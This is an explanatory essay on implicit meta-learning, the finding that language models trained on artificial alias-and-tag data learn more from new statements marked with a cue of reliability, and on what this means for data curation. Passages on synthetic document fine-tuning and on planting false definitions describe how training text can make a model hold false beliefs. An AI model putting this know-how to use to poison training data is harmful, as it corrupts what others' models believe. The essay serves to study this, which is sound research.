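# Do language models learn which documents are useful, and what follows for data curation and control?

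## What would it mean for a model to learn which documents are useful?

Implicit meta-learning is an effect in which ordinary training changes how much a language model learns from later documents, depending on features that mark those documents as useful. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) reported the effect in small, artificial experiments. The paper introduces it by contrasting Wikipedia with 4chan, an anonymous message board. Knowing what a Wikipedia article says helps predict a good deal of other text, while knowing what a 4chan post says usually helps less. A model might pick up that difference during training and then learn more from the next article than from the next post. If large models do this, the people who choose and label training text influence a model through the appearance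 of documents as well as their content.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In training, the penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of 3 bits.

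To lower the loss, the training software computes a gradient, which records for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

θ_new = θ − α ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and α for the step size. Each step uses a batch, a small sample of training examples whose gradients are averaged. A document therefore affects the model only through the updates it contributes to. The gradient also depends on the current parameters, so earlier training can change how a later document affects the model. Implicit meta-learning would be one case of this dependence.

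Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining uses a huge and varied collection of text, mostly web pages, and fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of chosen examples. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model, had 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion in the final stages, a ratio of about 130 to 1. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a "midtraining" stage between the two, on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text. Most experiments on implicit meta-learning use fine-tuning because it costs less, so applying their results to pretraining requires some extrapolation.

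### Usefulness, truth and quality

Document usefulness is how much knowing a document's content helps to predict other documents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave the idea informal, but the loss offers a natural way to write it down:

usefulness of d = (loss on other documents without knowledge of d) − (loss on other documents with knowledge of d)

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) similarly measures the value of both text in a prompt and fine-tuning by the bits they save on new queries. On this definition, a document's usefulness depends on the rest of the collection. A page on Portuguese tax law is useful if other pages deal with Portuguese taxes, and close to useless if none do.

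Whether a document is true doesn't determine whether it is useful. The serial number of somebody's refrigerator may be accurate and predict nothing else on the web. A page that explains the false claim that people use only a tenth of their brains helps to predict the many advertisements, film plots and forum arguments that repeat it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise this as a risk of their own finding, since conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings can give each other support that seems consistent.

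Some controlled evidence suggests that next-token training does not generally favour truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the share of probability that went to the correct solution, relative to every wrong solution his error generator could produce. A model that copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%. When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%, while three smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. Consistency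 does not seem to explain everything, because correct solutions still beat another kind of single-rule error by a few points. These are tiny models doing school mathematics, but the main contrast between random and consistent errors is what one would expect if training rewards whatever is regular enough to predict.

A source's reliability is how often its statements are right across many documents. In experiments, the word usually has a narrower meaning. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) defines the reliability of an invented news source as the proportion of other examples in the fine-tuning data that match it. This is a measure of usefulness, because a source that shared all the errors of the surrounding data would count as fully reliable.

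A higher quality score does not necessarily mean a more useful document. Developers often filter web text with a small classifier, and *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) explains that its score reflects how likely a document is to belong to a reference set the developers have chosen as good. FineWeb-Edu, a well-known classifier, instead predicts how "educational" a larger model would rate a page, from 0 to 5. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The mean FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across the three classifiers they tried, between 5% and a little over 7% of the documents went from failing a common filtering threshold to passing it.

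What those classifiers picked up on is a source cue: any feature of a document that hints at its usefulness, such as a web address, a tag, a named institution or a style. Models mostly have to make do with style. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how models judge sources, points out that developers pretrain on undifferentiated text without metadata, so whatever a model learns about telling sources apart must come mainly from superficial features of the writing. (Some developers now put a page's web address in front of its text during training.)

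### Memorising a document and internalising it

A model internalises a document if it later treats the content as true when answering related questions, without the document in the prompt. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". A model has memorised this sentence if it can complete it, and has internalised it if it suggests travelling to Rome when a user asks how to get to the Eiffel Tower.

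Berglund and colleagues found that models learned to recall a description much more easily than they learned to act on it. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. They then asked the model to reply as Pangolin, without mentioning German in the prompt. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model performed the right task at most 6% of the time, against 2% with no fine-tuning, a difference the researchers attribute to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17%. With enough data, even the smallest models in the study learned to recall the descriptions.

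Training loss is a poor guide to what a model has internalised. It measures how well the model predicts a document's own tokens, and two documents can reach the same loss while only one of them changes the model's later answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that their model reached practically identical training losses on statements from two invented sources, yet its later answers followed one source's statements more than the other's.

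### Information in the prompt and information in the weights

A model can also use a document in its prompt without any change to its parameters. The document influences the answer while it remains in the prompt, and its effect ends with the conversation. Researchers call this in-context learning. When the information comes from training and is absent from the prompt, they call it out-of-context learning or reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) illustrates out-of-context reasoning with the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers at once, with no written steps, must combine two stored facts internally.

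Models tend to use the same information more flexibly when it is in the prompt than when they are fine-tuned on it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities to test whether a model could give the name when shown the description. The model was close to perfect with the whole dataset in the prompt, but its accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning on sentences that always put the name first. The gap was smaller on other datasets, and it shrank when the fine-tuning set also included inferences that a model had drawn from the data.

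Another advantage of storing information in a model's weights rather than in its prompt is that readers usually cannot tell from an answer where the information came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model false facts in its prompt. When the model went along with such a fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. Models fine-tuned instead on thousands of generated documents that assumed the fact (synthetic document fine-tuning, or SDF) tended to assert it as their own knowledge.

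### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose that a model has trained on an encyclopedia and an anonymous forum, and that the encyclopedia has been the better guide to the rest of the data. The statement that the model "trusts" the encyclopedia could then mean any of these:

1. The model recognises the encyclopedia as the more reliable source.
2. The model prefers the encyclopedia's claim when it has stored conflicting claims from both.
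3. The model updates more on new text from the encyclopedia than on new text from the forum.

Recognition is the easiest to test because it needs no further training. A researcher can put two conflicting passages in the prompt, attribute each to a different source, and see which the model follows. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) ran this test on 13 open models with fictional facts and fictional sources. The models generally favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, although repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the order. The results also depend somewhat on the method. When the researchers asked the models directly which source was more credible, 38 of 195 comparisons came out significantly opposite to the models' behaviour. The test changes no weights, so it doesn't directly show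 what the models would learn from either source in training.

A model can prefer one stored claim over another only after training on both documents. Suppose the encyclopedia says that "bgn", a made-up name, means Charles Darwin, and the forum says it means Marie Curie. The model is then asked in which country bgn was born, with neither document in the prompt. A model that prefers the encyclopedia's claim answers England rather than Poland. Berglund and colleagues found this kind of preference when they fine-tuned GPT-3 on conflicting reports from two invented news sources. Their result doesn't show when the preference takes effect. The model may have learned the disfavored claim less well during training, or it may have learned both claims equally well and chosen between them when answering.

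The claim about updating concerns documents that do not conflict. In a summary of the work, Krasheninnikov imagines a Wikipedia page stating that "bgn" means Charles Darwin and a 4chan post stating that "qwe" means Marie Curie. Both names are new to the model, and it trains on both statements. If it updates more on encyclopedia text, it will later answer questions as if bgn were Darwin more often than as if qwe were Curie. Swapping the two sources should reverse the gap, which would show that the source is responsible and not something about Darwin. The model can update more on the new page because it shares features with pages that were useful for predicting other training data, even if the new page itself is not.

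To update more on one source than another, a model must recognise the source in some form, since its parameters must respond differently to the two cues. But a model could recognise a source without updating more on it. It might learn that one tag means roughly "is" and another "isn't", and apply those meanings correctly whenever the tags appear in a prompt. As Krasheninnikov notes, that would not explain why training on a new statement with the first tag should have a larger lasting effect on the weights.

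Published summaries sometimes treat these as the same. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites both Berglund and colleagues and Krasheninnikov and colleagues for the finding that models internalise information from reliable sources more. But Berglund and colleagues tested which of two conflicting reports a model recalls, while Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a two-stage experiment to test what a model learns from new statements. The distinction matters in practice because the evidence is uneven. Many models recognise credible sources, but *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that the apparent credibility of training documents made little difference to what a large model learned from them.

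### Meta-learning, designed and implicit

Meta-learning means learning how to learn: training on many tasks so that the model picks up the next one faster or better. The standard designed version is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. MAML looks for starting parameters from which a few gradient steps on a small amount of data will produce good results on a new task. For each training task it makes a trial update on a handful of examples,

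θ′ = θ − α ∇L_task(θ)

and then measures the loss of the updated parameters θ′ on fresh examples from the same task. The outer step adjusts the original θ to make that later loss, summed over tasks, as small as possible. MAML therefore optimises directly for how well the model will learn, and pays for it by computing a gradient through a gradient.

In implicit meta-learning, nobody specifies that outer objective, and training only lowers the loss on the current batch. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that their model nonetheless reached comparable parameters, from which updates on reliable-looking statements generalized to related questions better than updates on unreliable-looking ones. The comparison is partial because MAML seeks parameters that learn well from any task in its training distribution, while they observed a difference between two kinds of document.

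## Does a model learn more from new text that looks reliable?

The model learned more from new text that looked reliable in the experiment that gave rise to the idea of implicit meta-learning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. In Stage 1, the model could learn that statements beginning with one random string agreed with the rest of its training data and that statements beginning with another did not. Stage 2 consisted only of statements about new people, and each began with one of the same two strings. Afterwards, the model was more likely to answer questions as if a Stage 2 statement were true when it began with the string that had marked reliable statements in Stage 1.

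The effect has had several names. A 2023 workshop paper, *Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models*, called it "out-of-context meta-learning". *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) then called it "meta-out-of-context learning". The version published in 2024 kept the same design but changed the name to "implicit meta-learning" because, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues recall, many people had found the older term confusing.

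### Aliases, tags and definitions

The researchers started from a database of notable people and took the 2,000 men and 2,000 women who ranked highest for Wikipedia readership between 2015 and 2018. For each person they generated six questions with answers, covering gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality. They then replaced most of the names with aliases, which were random five-character strings. (The papers print three-character aliases such as xyz to make the examples readable.)

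A definition links an alias to a person. It consists of a tag, which is a random six-character string, followed by the alias and the person's name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Krasheninnikov and colleagues avoided the word "define" so that the model could not rely on what it had learned about definitions in pretraining. A longer sentence after the tag ("According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra") also worked, so this exact format isn't necessary.

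The experiment needs useful definitions, meaning that knowing who xyz is helps the model answer questions about xyz. Some questions can be answered without the definition, such as when nml announced the iPhone 4s. Some answers also reveal the identity, since a birth date of 20 July 356 BC identifies Alexander the Great almost as well as his name does. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore chose questions without such hints and made dates less precise, replacing years before 1900 with the century and years from 1900 to 1999 with the decade. They are not sure that changing the dates was necessary.

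### One alias for each tag

Suppose xyz is the alias for Cleopatra. Stage 1 contains a definition with the reliable tag that links xyz to Cleopatra. It also contains, as separate documents, questions and answers that agree with the definition. From these, the model can learn that xyz was a queen, was born in the 1st century BC and lived in Egypt.

A definition with the unreliable tag links the alias abc to Socrates. But the answers about abc all describe one real person, a king who lived in the United Kingdom and died in the 19th century, so only the definition is wrong. A model that relied on this definition would do worse on the questions about abc.

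In Stage 2, a definition with the reliable tag links the new alias bgn to Charles Darwin, and one with the unreliable tag links the new alias qwe to Marie Curie. No other training document mentions either alias. The researchers then ask the model what bgn and qwe did. Before Stage 2, the model has no information about either alias, and "king" is a sensible guess because the data contain so many royals. If the model has internalised a definition, it should answer "scientist". The researchers count Darwin's details as correct for bgn and Curie's as correct for qwe, even though definitions with the unreliable tag had always been wrong before.

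The full design has seven groups of people. In the 2023 version they divide as follows:

| Group | People | Definition in training | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, reliable tag | 1,000 | Agrees with the answers | Five per person |
| Stage 1, unreliable tag | 1,000 | Disagrees with the answers | Five per person |
| Stage 1, alias without a definition | 400 | None | Five per person |
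| Stage 1, real name kept | 400 | None | Five per person |
| Stage 2, reliable tag | 400 | Names the person used in scoring | None |
| Stage 2, unreliable tag | 400 | Names the person used in scoring | None |
| Unseen alias | 400 | None | None |

For people in Stage 1, the researchers tested the model on one of the six questions, chosen at random for each person and held out of training. For people in Stage 2, they tested it on all six questions, because none had appeared in training.

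### Training and scoring

Krasheninnikov and colleagues made each definition and each question-answer pair a separate training document. They padded each document to 64 tokens, rather than joining short documents together to fill the model's input as developers often do. The input therefore never contained a definition while the model was predicting an answer, so definitions could influence its answers only by changing its weights.

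Stage 1 lasted 20 epochs (passes through the data) and Stage 2 lasted 10, both with batches of 256 documents. Based on the group sizes above, Stage 1 had 14,000 question-answer pairs and 2,000 definitions, so the model's parameters were updated about 1,250 times. Stage 2 had 800 definitions, so they were updated 30 to 40 times. The model therefore had much more opportunity to learn how the tags behaved than to learn the new definitions.

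The researchers ran the whole procedure 20 times with different random seeds, each time drawing new aliases and tags and a new division of people into groups. Some strings may be easier for a language model to learn than others, and the model has certainly learned more about some people than about others. Over 20 fresh draws, these differences should not consistently favour the reliable tag.

They scored answers by exact match, the share of questions for which the model's answer is identical to one of the acceptable answers. This doesn't correct for guessing. The sample is half men and half women, so a model that knew nothing and always answered "male" would get half of the gender questions right. That alone would add about 8 percentage points to its average over the six questions.

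### What the model learned in Stage 1

After Stage 1, the model answered held-out questions better for aliases with a reliable definition than for aliases with no definition. Ordinary training should produce this result, because connecting xyz with Cleopatra helps the model predict the training answers about xyz, which lowers the loss.

The model did slightly worse on aliases with an unreliable definition than on aliases with no definition. It must have absorbed some of the false definitions, even though doing so could only hurt its predictions of the training answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found this a little surprising and concluded that usefulness for predicting other data cannot be the only reason a model internalises a statement. One possible explanation is that training on any sentence that links abc to Socrates may make the model associate the two somewhat, whatever the other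 documents contain, but the experiment doesn't establish whether this is the cause.

Two baselines help to interpret these scores. The first is the group of people whose real names the researchers kept. The model's accuracy on this group was fairly close to its accuracy on aliases without definitions, even though it could use everything it knew about these people from pretraining. Five answers about an unknown person evidently make a sixth much easier to guess. Somebody born in the 18th century, for example, must have died in the 18th or the 19th. The second baseline is the group of aliases that the model had never seen. The model's accuracy on these was well above zero, because questions about gender or occupation have few plausible answers, but it was lower than for aliases with five known answers.

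Meta-learning isn't needed to explain the results so far. The model learned more from the reliable definitions, which helped to predict other documents in the same training set, than from the unreliable ones, which did not.

### Why Stage 2 is the decisive test

That explanation does not apply to Stage 2, which contains no questions. Learning that bgn is Darwin or that qwe is Curie therefore cannot help the model predict anything else in the data.

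Its people and aliases are also new, so the model cannot have picked up hints about bgn or qwe earlier. The tags are random strings that had no meaning before fine-tuning, and Stage 1 contains them equally often, so the model is no more familiar with one than with the other. The difference between them is that definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the Stage 1 answers, while those with the unreliable tag did not. If the model learns more from new definitions with the reliable tag, then Stage 1 must have changed how it responds to the tags.

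The effect does not depend much on the order of training. When the researchers mixed all the data and trained in a single stage, the effect was about as strong. They consider that version less clean because the model learns both sets of data at once, and each could affect how it learns the other. With two stages, the model can learn how reliable the tags are before it sees any of the new definitions.

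### The main result

The quantity of interest is a difference between two accuracies, both measured after Stage 2:

IML gap = accuracy on new aliases with the reliable tag − accuracy on new aliases with the unreliable tag

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a positive gap on the six ordinary questions. They then tested the model with four direct questions about who the alias is: what the name of xyz is, what xyz means, what xyz stands for, and who xyz is. The gap was positive for all four and substantially larger than on ordinary questions. The fine-tuning data contained no questions of this kind, so the model had not simply practised the form of the answer.

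Part of the reason for the larger gap is probably arithmetic. Suppose that the model has internalised a share p of the definitions with a given tag. On aliases it has internalised, it answers correctly with probability k, and on the rest it guesses correctly with probability g. Its accuracy is then pk + (1 − p)g, and the difference between the two tags comes to

gap = (p_reliable − p_unreliable)(k − g)

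On ordinary questions, g is fairly high because there are few genders and occupations to choose from, and k is well below 1 because a model of this size hasn't learned when every famous person died. On direct questions, g is close to zero because a correct guess has to pick one name out of thousands. As an invented example, suppose the model had internalised 20 percentage points more of the reliable definitions. With k at 0.6 and g at 0.3, the gap on ordinary questions would be 6 points. With k at 0.9 and g at 0, it would be 18. A small gap in the scores can therefore come from a much larger difference in what the model learned.

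The ordinary questions are still better evidence of internalising than the direct ones. Answering a direct question takes little more than recalling the name that stood next to the alias in the definition. To answer an ordinary question about what bgn did, the model has to connect bgn with Darwin and Darwin with science, and only the first connection was in the fine-tuning data.

When asked directly about the Stage 1 aliases with false definitions, the model never gave the name of the person whom the answers about abc actually described. This is odd because it had learned five facts about that person, enough to help with a sixth.

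The training losses for the two kinds of definition were almost identical within each stage, so better memorisation of the reliable definitions cannot explain the gap.

As with the conflicting news reports that Berglund and colleagues used, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the difference arises during training or only when the model answers. But the test questions contain no tags, so to discount a definition while answering, the model would have to recover from its weights which tag had appeared with qwe in training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for signs of this inside the network and found none for definitions in the standard word order.

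### The same definitions in the prompt

A companion experiment used the same data but placed each definition directly before the questions about its alias. The researchers trained the model only on the Stage 1 data and kept the Stage 2 aliases for testing, so each Stage 2 alias first appeared in a prompt, alongside its definition.

The model learned to rely on definitions tagged reliable and to ignore those tagged unreliable, and it did the same for the new aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count this as in-context learning rather than implicit meta-learning, because the model never trains on the new definitions and so can't learn more from some than from others.

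The comparison is useful because it separates recognising a reliable source from updating more on it. When the definition is in the prompt, the model can read the tag and apply what it knows about that tag. In the main experiment, the model no longer sees the tag when it answers the question, so the tag can affect the answer only by changing the effect of the training step, or at least by leaving some trace in the weights.

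### How much weight the result can bear

Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge several limits. All their data are artificial, and they say an important next step is to test the effect on the kind of data that real language models train on. They have no conclusive explanation of the effect. They measure internalising through particular question sets without defining it formally, so it is hard to tell when another experiment has found the same thing. Their later summary still lists how to distinguish implicit meta-learning from more mundane forms of generalization as an open question.

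The effect is also modest in some experiments. With a second dataset, on films, books and other creative works, the gap on ordinary questions was smaller than with famous people, and the researchers attribute this to harder questions. They describe the effect as weak, though statistically very clear, in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles. These sizes are difficult to compare because the gap depends on k and g as well as on learning. The difference in how much a model learns from each source is also one of degree, since it absorbed some of the unreliable definitions even in Stage 1, where they were always false.

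Random tags make the result easier to interpret, because the model has no earlier associations with them. But they are also far more conspicuous than the signs of reliability in ordinary text. Each definition is only a few tokens long, and its tag always comes first, in the same form, with no other cues around it. On the web, the equivalent cue might be a turn of phrase, or a web address that the model never sees. The names of people and institutions are also subtler cues, and they made little difference in *Believe It or Not*.

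### Did the model just learn "is" and "is not"?

A simpler description of these results is that the model understood what it read, with no need to invoke learning to learn. On this view, the model learned in Stage 1 that one tag means "is" and the other means "is not". In Stage 2 it trained on statements that amounted to "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe isn't Curie". Anyone who understood those two statements would know who bgn is but almost nothing about qwe.

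Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept this as an insightful interpretation but deny that it explains the result. Their main reply is that knowing what the tags mean need not change how the model updates. Stage 2 training directly rewards the model only for making the text of the definitions more probable. They also doubt that anyone who held the "is" and "is not" view would have predicted the result.

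The Stage 1 results are also some evidence against the deflationary view. If the model had learned to read the unreliable tag simply as "is not", definitions with that tag should have done no harm, since being told that abc isn't Socrates is no reason to answer questions about abc as if he were. But the model scored slightly lower on aliases with those definitions than on aliases with no definition, so it had learned at most to partly discount them.

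The researchers also skipped Stage 1 and fine-tuned the model only on Stage 2 definitions, with "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. A pretrained model already knows both expressions, so if the meaning of the tags fully explained the main result, this experiment should have reproduced it, but it reproduced only half. The model internalised the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when tested with direct questions about who an alias was, but not when tested with questions about attributes such as the country where the person lived. Random tags had produced a gap on both kinds of question after Stage 1 training.

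This counts against the deflationary view, but less than it first seems to. Leaving out Stage 1 removed the lesson about reliability, but it also removed 14,000 practice questions, most of them about aliases. Without that practice, the model may have failed to connect an alias with a person's attributes. The attribute questions would then show no gap, regardless of what the words meant. A fairer comparison would keep the Stage 1 questions, drop the Stage 1 definitions, and then train on "is" and "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues report the ablation in a footnote and give only the direction of the results.

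Even if the deflationary view is correct, a string that meant nothing before Stage 1 still acquired a role there, and that role changed what the model learned from new text. The view matters more for conclusions about real sources. "Qwe isn't Curie" denies the link, while "qwe is Curie, according to an unreliable source" offers weak evidence for it. In the main experiment the unreliable tag was wrong every time, so the model did not need to distinguish the two claims. An anonymous forum is right much of the time, and no single word like "not" expresses how far to believe it. Tags that are right only some of the time are closer to that situation, and when the researchers varied the tags' reliability, the gap grew as the tags became more reliable.

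## How far does the learned preference generalise?

The gap between reliable and unreliable tags persisted through many changes to the experiment, including a change from text to images. It mostly disappeared when the definitions had a different word order, and it was hard to find in small language models.

### Tags that are sometimes wrong

In the main experiment, reliable-tag definitions always agreed with the Stage 1 answers and unreliable-tag definitions never did. Krasheninnikov and colleagues loosened this link by adding reliable-tag definitions that contradicted the answers and unreliable-tag definitions that agreed with them. They then varied α (alpha), the share of cases in which the tag correctly signals whether the definition agrees with the answers:

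α = (aliases with a reliable tag and a true definition) / (all aliases with a reliable tag)

"True" here means only that the definition agrees with the training answers. The researchers also set the share of false definitions under the unreliable tag to α. The main experiment therefore has α = 1, and at α = 0.5 the tags carry no information.

At α = 0.5, the tags made no difference, and the model internalised definitions based only on whether they agreed with the answers. This control shows that two arbitrary strings do not produce a gap by themselves. As α rose, the gap grew, and the model also became more accurate on aliases with true definitions under the reliable tag. False statements from a source therefore seem to reduce what a model learns from the true ones.

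At α = 0.95, a definition's tag mattered more than whether the definition was consistent with the training answers. Suppose each tag has 1,000 definitions in Stage 1, so that 50 reliable-tag definitions are false and 50 unreliable-tag definitions are true. One of the false reliable-tag definitions links the alias mno to Isaac Newton, although the training answers about mno describe a queen who lived in Egypt in the 1st century BC. One of the true unreliable-tag definitions links rst to Mozart, and the answers about rst fit him. When asked directly who each alias is, the model tends to give Newton for mno more readily than Mozart for rst.

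A careful reader of the same data would do the opposite, rejecting Newton for mno and accepting Mozart for rst. The answers about mno rule Newton out, however reliable the source usually is. For rst, the odds based on the tag alone are 19 to 1 against the definition. But if each of the five training answers would fit a randomly chosen person one time in five, all five would fit by chance only once in 3,125 cases, which moves the odds to about 164 to 1 in favour of Mozart.

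The model had therefore learned something about each source that could outweigh the evidence about a particular statement. The comparison probably exaggerates this effect, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a direct question, which favours the name in the definition over a person the answers never name. The result may reflect the model's weak use of the answers as much as the strength of its preference for the tag. The comparison also used Stage 1 aliases, so it doesn't measure how much the model updates on new statements.

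### Word order

A definition has three parts, which can appear in six orders. The researchers ran the two-stage experiment with each order, using 20 random seeds, and obtained these results for Stage 2:

| Order of the definition | Gap on direct questions | Gap on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, alias, name | Yes | Yes |
| Alias, tag, name | Yes | Yes |
| Alias, name, tag | No | Yes, but weaker |
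| Name, alias, tag | No | Apparently, but of doubtful origin |
| Tag, name, alias | No | No |
| Name, tag, alias | No | No |

On direct questions, then, the effect appears only if the real name comes last. When the alias comes last, the effect is probably missing because of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" directly rewards a left-to-right model for predicting B after A, while the reverse question requires it to predict A after B. A definition that puts Darwin before bgn trains the model to produce "bgn" after "Darwin", but every test question supplies bgn and requires information about Darwin. If the model can't use either kind of definition to answer the questions, its answers can't show a gap between the two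 kinds, whatever it has learned about the tags.

Newer work suggests that this limit depends on the training method and data. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared methods that train a model to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. These methods helped with reversed questions only when training made the model predict the entity that the reversed question asks for, and even then the model seemed to store the two directions as separate facts. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports overcoming the problem in left-to-right models by changing only the training data. A collection of documents that states the same fact in both directions might also avoid it. Neither paper tests whether source cues affect reversed facts once a model can answer reversed questions.

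The order "alias, name, tag" is more informative about the tag. The name still follows the alias, so the model can learn the link. In Stage 1, it learned more from true definitions than from false ones on all five sets of questions. In Stage 2, however, the gap disappeared on direct questions and shrank on ordinary ones. A left-to-right model predicts the name before it has read the tag, so the tag can't affect how strongly the model learns to produce that name. The tag can influence the update only through the model's prediction of the tag itself. This suggests that a source cue at the end of a document would have less effect than one at the beginning, though the experiment used definitions of only a few tokens.

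The result for "name, alias, tag" is probably not the same effect. Stage 1 showed no significant difference between the tags. In Stage 2, accuracy fell both for the new aliases with the unreliable tag and for aliases that had never appeared in training. The latter had no definitions, so something other than learning from a trusted source must have caused their decline.

### Model size and architecture

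Among Pythia models, the gap first becomes visible at about 1 billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found it in the larger models of the older open GPT-Neo family and in Meta's Llama-2-7B. Their second dataset covers 6,900 creative works, with four questions about each, on details such as its genre, setting or director's first name. Pythia-2.8B showed the gap on every type of question across 30 seeds. Among the GPT-Neo models, only the largest showed it on this dataset.

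The scores don't establish that small models cannot learn to favour a source. To answer an ordinary question about bgn, a model must recall facts about Darwin, and small models recall fewer facts about famous people. This lowers k, the accuracy on internalised aliases in the formula for the gap, so the same difference in learning produces a smaller gap. If k exceeded guessing by only 5 points, the 6-point gap in the earlier example would shrink to 1 point, which is easy to miss. The same effect would also explain why the dataset on creative works required a larger model.

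The evidence from T5-3B is much weaker. T5 is an encoder-decoder model, which reads the input with one part of the network and writes the output with another. The researchers gave it the tag and alias as input and trained it to produce the name, so unlike Pythia it never had to predict the tag or the alias. Single-stage training seemed to produce the effect, but accuracy was falling at the same time, and the researchers say it isn't clear what was happening. In two-stage training on famous people, the Stage 1 difference was barely visible. The appendix describes a clear effect there, but calls it in-context learning, apparently a slip for implicit meta-learning. On creative works, neither effect seemed to be present. The paper's main text counts T5 as a replication and concludes that the phenomenon is not specific to decoder-only models such as Pythia, but these results are too mixed to support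 that conclusion.

### Models with no knowledge of language

All the experiments so far used models already trained on a great deal of text, including plenty about which sources people trust. To test whether this matters, the researchers trained a model from scratch on number puzzles. It used the Pythia-70M design, in which 19 million of the 70 million parameters lie outside the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers.

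Each alias stood for a whole number from 0 to 99. A definition gave a tag, an alias and its number. A question gave an alias and eight numbers, and the model had to answer "Yes" if the alias's number was among them and "No" otherwise. Stage 1 used 80% of the 8,000 aliases, with 12 questions each, and Stage 2 used the rest, with definitions only. A weak gap appeared in Stage 2 over 50 seeds. The effect therefore requires neither pretraining on language nor a billion parameters, so the threshold in Pythia is less likely to reflect a minimum size for learning about sources.

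When the researchers increased the number of Stage 1 questions per alias in the puzzles, accuracy could reach 99%, but true definitions stopped making a difference in either stage. The original 12 questions were in principle enough to identify the number. Half of them had the answer "Yes", and if the lists are random, the chance that any wrong number appears in all six of those lists is about 1 in 80,000. The small model evidently could not make full use of this information at first. Extra questions allowed it to do without the definitions, which were then no longer useful, though they were as accurate as before. This fits the idea that models learn to favour useful documents rather than true ones. They may not learn to favour a perfectly reliable source if they can easily learn the same things elsewhere.

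The researchers then tried a convolutional image network with 28.6 million parameters, which applies the same small filters across an image. Each alias was a three-by-three grid of handwritten digits from a standard collection, and each cell had a hidden label. A definition showed the grid with a row of black and white squares at the top, which served as the definition's tag, and the network had to output all nine labels. A question highlighted one digit, and the network had to output only that cell's label. The researchers left one cell of each grid out of the training questions, so the network could learn that cell's label only from a definition.

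With at least 50 aliases, the network did much better on questions about new grids if their definitions had the reliable pattern, and the advantage increased with the number of aliases. This version trained on all the data in one stage, so it lacks the clean separation of the two-stage design. In his summary, Krasheninnikov calls the setting "somewhat contrived". The result still shows that the effect needs neither words nor the transformer architecture behind modern language models. He leaves open whether it would occur in random forests, which combine many decision trees and do not learn by gradient descent. The training procedure does seem to matter, since the effect in Pythia weakens as batches get larger.

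### Trust, distrust or both?

If the model learns more from definitions with the reliable tag than from those with the unreliable tag, Stage 1 might have taught it to learn more from the former, less from the latter, or both. Testing a tag that never appeared in Stage 1 can help distinguish these explanations. If Stage 1 only increased learning from the reliable tag, the model should learn as little from definitions with the new tag as from those with the unreliable tag. If it only reduced learning from the unreliable tag, the model should learn as much from definitions with the new tag as from those with the reliable tag. If it did both, the result for the new tag should fall in between.

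The result fits none of these predictions. On direct questions, the model internalised definitions with the never-seen tag better than those with the reliable tag. This counts against the suggestion in the paper's title that models may "trust more reliable sources", since the reliable tag had a perfect record and the never-seen tag had none.

One possible explanation is that Stage 1 made the model less responsive to both familiar tags, especially the unreliable one. By the end of Stage 1, the reliable tag had appeared before a thousand aliases and names, 20 times each. New definitions with that tag may have had to compete with those associations, while a new tag had none. A new tag may also have helped because an unexpected string could cause larger updates. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities from the model learning to discount the unreliable tag.

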